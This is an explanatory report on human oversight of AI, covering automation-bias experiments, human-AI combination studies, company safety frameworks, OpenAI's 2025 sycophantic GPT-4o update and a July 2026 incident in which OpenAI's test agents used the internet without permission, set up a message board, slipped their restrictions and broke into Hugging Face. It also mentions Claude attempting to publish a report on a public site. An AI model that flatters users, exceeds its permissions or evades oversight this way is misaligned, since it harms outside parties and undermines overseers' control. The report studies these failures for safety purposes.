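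The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety software flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones, so automatic mode would have had slightly more harm despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule this out.

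### What people notice when they supervise an agent

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

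The 34 participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because the requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. People tend to keep looking for problems when they encounter them often. The seven actions that deserved a refusal also varied in how objectionable they were. Only seven participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have thought the call was a good idea, so the 59.6% partly reflects personal preference.

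Yan gave another 44 participants a model that approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven. They did no better than the people who reviewed everything, even though they had fewer requests to read and a higher proportion of those requests were bad.

Flaws in finished work are even harder to find when nothing looks wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 programmers complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5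 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have exposed few of the misses.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself. Participants who were more skilled in the programming language did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

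In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks, so Dissanayake and colleagues could test whether an obvious failure makes people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise, but the pattern suggests that a visible failure may not keep reviewers alert for long.

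Reviewers who check an AI agent's code carefully may also approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the code does not make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

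Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of seven types of action. All of these results rely on developers' accounts of their own behaviour, and the sample was not representative.

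### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors who consult an AI about a diagnosis face fewer decisions than someone supervising a coding agent, and they have years of training in the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training in AI would also protect them from its errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual references. Half received the suggestions unaltered, and the researchers inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

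Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. Using the suggestions was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used them.

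Only three of the altered group's six cases contained errors. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones would average about 28 points. The trial was small, the cases were invented, and an AI that is wrong half the time would be unusually bad. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

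*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated and had a high error rate, so the experiment shows how far trust can mislead readers but does not measure how often this happens in clinics.

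In breast screening, two readers often assess each image, one after the other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more readily if it came from an AI than if it came from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Even so, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

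### Hiring and lending

If an AI tool slightly prefers men, each recommendation can look reasonable, and the discrimination appears only across many cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents such discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times.

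The applicants were real people who had earlier either spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

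The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. On their own, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its discrimination, because a slight push in one direction adds up over thousands of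 choices.

The experiment involved a few euros and a sum-adding contest, and its AI was a simple statistical model, not a generative one. The payments also rewarded picking strong performers but not fairness. That may be realistic, since professionals in follow-up interviews put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and those who considered the AI's list before searching produced the fairest lists.

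The comparison was not randomised, because recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the AI, often based on how difficult the job looked. One of the two researchers also works at Jobindex. But much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from what each group saw about the candidates. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, while the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality beside the AI's score.

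### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured the performance of an AI alone, a person alone and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of zero means no difference.

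Combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone, but scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result is at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results. This loss is small, and it varied greatly between experiments.

The relative skill of the person and the AI made the biggest difference. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (effect size g = +0.46). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by itself (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know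 when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and few of them involved generative AI, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It was also not entirely stable over that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

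In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results, so that the analysis can update automatically as new work appears.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 2020 to mid-2023 | 420 papers, up to October 2026 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
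| Combination against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the row above | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The pattern has persisted despite the change in technology. The newer estimate of the loss is somewhat larger, but the intervals overlap, so the difference does not show that combinations have become worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the second analysis included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and the agents may have misread others. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, it probably under-represents the newest models.

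The figures undermine the assumption that adding a person can only help, but neither analysis settles whether a hospital should keep its reviewers. The comparison uses whichever party turned out to be better, which an organisation often does not know in advance. An average score also treats all mistakes alike. A physician who makes many drafts slightly worse but stops one fatal dose could lower the average and still be well worth keeping.

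### Why no rule for combining judgements is safe everywhere

Some of the difficulty would remain even if reviewers never tired and never deferred to a machine. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more parties who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each party is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A fixed rule then combines the probabilities into a single decision, for example by averaging them or following the most confident party. Peng and colleagues proved that any such rule either follows the same party essentially every time or, in some situations, is less accurate than the least accurate party.

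Suppose a physician and an AI each check the same 13 drafts, four of which are bad. The physician flags two of the bad drafts, the AI flags the other two, and both flag the same sound draft. Each rates the three drafts it flags as 67% likely to be bad and the ten it passes as 80% likely to be sound, and each is right about ten drafts. If the hospital follows whichever of them is more confident about each draft, it will send all four bad drafts, because each was passed with 80% confidence and flagged with only 67%. It will also hold back the sound draft that both flagged, so it will be right about only eight.

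The physician and the AI both give honest probabilities here, but those probabilities do not show how their mistakes overlap. Blocking every draft that either of them flags would have been right about 12 of the 13. If they had instead caught the same bad drafts and raised different false alarms, that rule could have done worse than either of them alone. To choose a good rule, the hospital needs a record of how the two have performed on the same cases, or good reason to think that their errors are independent.

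The theorem shows that every such rule does badly in some situations, but not that those situations are common. It also counts a missed fatal dose and a needless correction as equal errors. The one exception is that following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain, because nothing the other party knows could change the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main decision and asking the other only to override obvious mistakes. A physician could override an instruction to take methotrexate daily for arthritis, but the experiments with programmers and radiologists show that reviewers can easily miss mistakes that would be obvious on a closer look.

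## What makes human review more reliable?

Reviewers can stop a bad output only if they have the information to recognise it, enough time to look, the competence to judge it, a motive to take care and the power to act. A physician who checks AI-drafted replies on a phone between appointments, without the patient's medication list, lacks at least the time and the information, and training the physician to be more sceptical of AI would not provide either.

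### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 meeting of researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany, divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people need the relevant information, and they have to notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time available. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a physician's approval on every draft doesn't by itself show that the oversight is effective.

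The framework also divides the work among several people. At the hospital, a physician would correct single drafts, a specialist would look for patterns across hundreds of them, and a compliance officer could insist on changes to the system. Someone has to look at the whole set to catch a slight bias like the one found in the hiring experiment. But sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they found two people formally in charge of oversight and a risk that each would leave it to the other. They tried the framework on four such examples but did not measure whether it prevents harm.

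Reviewers are often short of time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak and checking there, or about concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops did not test which approach caught more errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathology experts they studied gave an AI's estimates more weight under time pressure.

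Managers can undermine a reviewer's motive to check carefully by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. They can also formally allow reviewers to reject outputs but discourage them from doing so. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) proposes three tests of whether a person's involvement is real: controllability (people must be able to change what the system does), authority (the reviewer must have permission to act on a disagreement) and contestability (the person affected must be able to challenge the result). Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, points out that an override does little good if the reviewer has no time to use it.

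Contestability involves the person affected by an AI's output, whom most discussions of oversight leave out. A patient, for example, cannot question an AI's part in a reply without knowing that an AI drafted it.

### Warning cues

A warning can help a busy reviewer decide where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial of 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, the participants had training in AI and judged six written cases, three of which had errors planted in the AI's advice. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

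Three models from different companies gave each recommendation a confidence rating, and the average determined its colour. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant a higher average that was still below 100%, and green meant that all three models gave a rating of 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or very small. They saw both cues together, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Because the score averages sound and flawed cases, it is also unclear whether red lights discouraged some physicians from following good advice.

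A larger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors, which may have made them easy to spot for a model reading the recommendation afresh. The rating models might miss an error that ChatGPT makes on its own, especially since one of the three was GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. A green light beside such an error could make the physician less careful than if there were no light.

The AI can also give no advice when it is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this lessens the harm from automation bias but leads people to miss more real problems (false negatives). The form of the advice also matters. In an experiment reported in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed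 several possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well.

### Feedback

Explanations may help mainly when people later find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, had no practice and never learned the correct answers. Only ten studies included any outcome feedback (telling people the right answer after each case).

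As in the original analysis, a positive Hedges' g means that people and AI together performed better than either did alone. The credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.

| What participants received | Results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
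| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Only the result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and it is negative. One plausible reason is that explanations make wrong answers more convincing, and people who never see the right answers cannot learn when to distrust the explanations. The evidence that feedback solves this problem is weaker. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time.

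Feedback is also harder to arrange at work than in an experiment. A programmer may learn within minutes that approved code has failed a test, but a physician who approves a wrong dose may never hear about it, because the patient notices the mistake or goes to another hospital. The hospital could have a pharmacist check a sample of sent replies and tell each physician the results. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable.

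### AI help for the reviewer

When reviewers cannot judge an answer alone, an AI can supply arguments or suggest what to check. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments with this kind of help. The participants were members of the public and freelancers, who mostly worked on subjects they did not know. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model that answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. Participants got 71% of the questions right, slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it made people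 more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs a fresh test. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no measurable effect.

The other experiment gave people far more time. After reading an answer from GPT-4, 106 paid freelancers researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each. About half also received a checklist written by GPT-4. Those with the checklist got 73% right, those without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

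These participants had time and access to information, two of the conditions for good review, but they lacked competence in the subject. A physician is better able to judge a dose than a freelancer is to judge a sentence in Lojban. The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably done well by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Both models are now old, and people who rely on spotting contradictions will find it harder to review a newer model that contradicts itself less often.

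### Plans instead of commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands, which may mean that they review plans better. There are good reasons to expect this. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, there are fewer plans than commands, and changing a plan takes little effort because the work has not started.

The two percentages could differ this much even if people reviewed plans and commands equally carefully. Suppose that 39 in 100 plans need changes and one in 100 commands is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would then reject 39% of the plans and 1% of the commands. Users also influence which commands they see. Anthropic reports that 62% of them have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant similar flaws in plans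 and commands and count how many of each reviewers catch. Anthropic has published such a test for commands, but not for plans.

Reviewing a plan doesn't catch every problem, because agents sometimes take steps the plan didn't include. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site instead. A plan to upload the report would probably not have mentioned that step. The company's classifier blocked the action and prompted the user for a decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to requiring approval for each action. Otherwise, people review the overall plan and the few commands that look suspicious, and software checks the rest.

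### Checkpoints

An organisation can also require a person's approval at a few fixed points. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the main experiment, 100 runs had no human involvement. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the finished paper, and fixed code handled the data and statistics instead of code written by the model. The person approved the question and method before seeing any results, so an exciting result could not influence those decisions. Expert graders found critical flaws in 72% of the runs without human involvement and 16% of the runs with human approval and fixed code.

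The whole improvement cannot be attributed to people, because the fixed code changed at the same time. Zhu and colleagues used the remaining 80 runs to separate the effects of the two changes, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Share of runs that failed | With human checkpoints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain it.

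The definition of failure also favours checkpoints, because a run counted as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed paper. In one such run, the agents tried to measure how health insurance affected rural residents by comparing them with city dwellers. The comparison would have been valid only if the two groups had followed the same trend beforehand, and a standard test showed that they had not. Early drafts understated the problem, but the person refused to approve the paper.

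Counting that refusal as a success makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but it also means that a person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with checkpoints lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 weak studies were therefore not counted, probably because someone stopped them. The system still did better on a measure that gives no credit for stopping studies, as 65% of its runs had a credible method, compared with 31% of the unsupervised runs.

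### Dividing the work in breast screening

The largest test of a redesigned review process comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI scored one group's mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing and would never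 have caused harm.

Unlike generative AI, this system answered one question about a standard type of image, and researchers could check its scores against later cancer diagnoses. A drafted reply to a patient can be wrong in many ways, and hospitals have no comparably tested score for deciding which drafts need a second reader. The radiologists also examined the mammogram itself, while a physician reviewing a draft starts from the AI's finished text and may never open the patient's chart. A hospital could still have its reviewers spend more of their time on the riskiest cases, such as any message that mentions a dose.

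### Small samples and written cases

No other remedy here has support from a trial of that size. The evidence for warning cues comes from 72 physicians and six written cases, with no real patients. Some of the evidence that expertise protects reviewers is also limited. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced radiology trainees had about one eleventh the odds of showing automation bias, but only 20 trainees took part and they read descriptions instead of images. The evidence that seeing arguments for both sides helps comes from four questions per person, and the evidence for the separate effect of human checkpoints comes from 20 runs per combination. The research on feedback covers many more people, but none of those 74 studies compared reviewers who received feedback with similar reviewers who did not.

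## What can an organisation do, and what happens when it misses a warning?

Reviewers do not control most of the conditions for good review. A hospital decides how many drafts a physician must check in an hour, and a provider decides whether a model goes on sale. Organisations make these decisions through rules about who looks for problems, who hears about them and who can stop the work. A provider can test a model, hold it back or withdraw it. A deployer has less power over the model, but it can choose what to buy, what staff may use it for and what records to keep.

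Much of the public evidence about these measures comes from failures, because companies rarely explain in the same detail why a release went well.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards it must have, depending on what its models can do. The company names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add safeguards before it goes further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and some laws now require them.

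Setting the threshold early is meant to settle a question that would be hard to decide fairly once a model is finished and a competitor is about to release its own. Someone still has to apply the rules. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group from several parts of the company judges what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security.

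Some companies also publish the reasoning behind their judgements. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment did exist, it says, its other measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Critics can dispute one of these claims without rejecting the rest. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, but that review was not independent.

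A company can change the rules it sets for itself. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, since companies set some thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the ability in question. But a company could also change its thresholds because it is under pressure to release a model.

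### The decision to release

Frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks. For other risks, a provider relies on its ordinary tests and on someone's judgement of the results. After one such judgement went wrong, OpenAI described how it makes them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In spring 2025, OpenAI checked each update to ChatGPT in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". The company also ran safety tests, which could block a launch and mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

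An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model went through this process in April. It made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. None of the tests measured these effects. The automated results looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

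The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. People often like being agreed with, so a trial that measures how much they like a model will tend to favour a flattering one. OpenAI had also just added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards, and it looked at the same kind of rating in the trial, so it had in effect partly trained the model to do well in the trial.

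The testers' doubts were more valuable because they came from a different source. They were also vague, and a company that held back every update a tester disliked would release very little. A manager would want to know how often such doubts had been right before. Without that record, it is reasonable to compare the consequences of each possible mistake. A delay would have kept a possibly better product from users for a few weeks, while the launch affected people who go to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

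OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the model's flattery was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few people first and widens access gradually, so that a problem affects fewer of them. Shah and colleagues propose a related measure, giving risky abilities only to vetted users. OpenAI did run a small trial first, but a company cannot detect flattery in such a trial if it measures only satisfaction. The full release then happened too quickly for OpenAI to learn much along the way.

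OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. It also planned an extra phase for some launches, in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the tests as a safety measure, to find out how good its models were at hacking. The agent that did most of the damage used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applies only before a release would not have covered it, and the European Union's duty to report serious incidents might not have either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have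 prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. They give this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using the internet without permission and exchanging messages | Training and testing went on |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
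| July 5 | After an internal service failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it | They opened an incident and repaired the service; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody noticed agents breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an attacker had got in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests |
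| July 20 | Staff connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

People at OpenAI saw part of the problem at three points before the break-in. One team saw the agents' messages in May, and the June 27 responders traced their alert to agents using a message board they had set up. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident and decided whether to resume the tests did not know that agents had set up such a board, or understand why it mattered that agents meant to work alone were communicating.

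They therefore treated the incident as a software fault. They sensibly closed the weakness they had found and removed the exposed passwords, but the agents were still inclined to look for a way around their restrictions and were back on the internet by July 8, a day after the tests resumed.

The June 27 decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Anyone monitoring a hacking test expects suspicious activity, so they may assume that the test explains any alert traced back to it. OpenAI also found that behaviour like this did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, which made it less clear who should respond. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary it wrote that they "should have" done so.

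OpenAI only learned that its own agents were responsible a week after the break-in, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

OpenAI had software that could have helped, but it did not cover these tests. The company's chain-of-thought monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or sabotage, and they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the result is better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch something new. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it,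 and nobody stopped the test on June 27.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Leaving the safeguards on would defeat much of the test's purpose, so a provider that tests without them needs stronger barriers around the test and closer attention from staff.

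Even shutting the models down took time. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was off, but they found another version and shut it down on July 29. To stop a model completely, an organisation needs to know where every copy is running.

OpenAI paused part of its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, it delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

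### Who has to prove what

Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the people on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own wording, pausing is left to people. The company is still building software that would end a test if nobody answered an alert, and hopes eventually to add fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

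The pause is the more important change. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now they would need to show that the alert was false before the test could continue. If each step took the full 30 minutes, agents would have about an hour after the monitor detected them. That would have been quick enough in July, when much of the intrusion took place over 13 hours, according to The Next Web, but a faster attack could do serious damage in an hour.

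A rule about uncertainty does little when people are confidently wrong. The June 27 responders had an explanation for their alert and might have dismissed it as harmless even under the new rule. Staff who have just investigated 19 false alarms, each while an impatient research team waited, may also be quick to dismiss the next alert.

OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to particular teams, and rules about who can approve a restart. These measures address the July failure more directly. If staff had been required to report any unauthorised internet use straight to the leaders of incident response, those leaders would have heard about it in May, however the team that saw it interpreted it.

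Protected channels let staff report a danger to the board or a regulator without going through a manager or fearing dismissal. They are most useful when managers would prefer not to hear the news. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team that saw the internet access in May was afraid to speak up. It may have told someone, or may not have realised that anyone else needed to know. A clear rule about whom to tell might solve that problem, but protection against retaliation would not.

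### What outside reviewers can see

An outsider can check whether a company is following its own framework. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done several such reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

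The next dispute was about how much AI speeds up the development of more AI, for which Anthropic's framework has an early warning threshold. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

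The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

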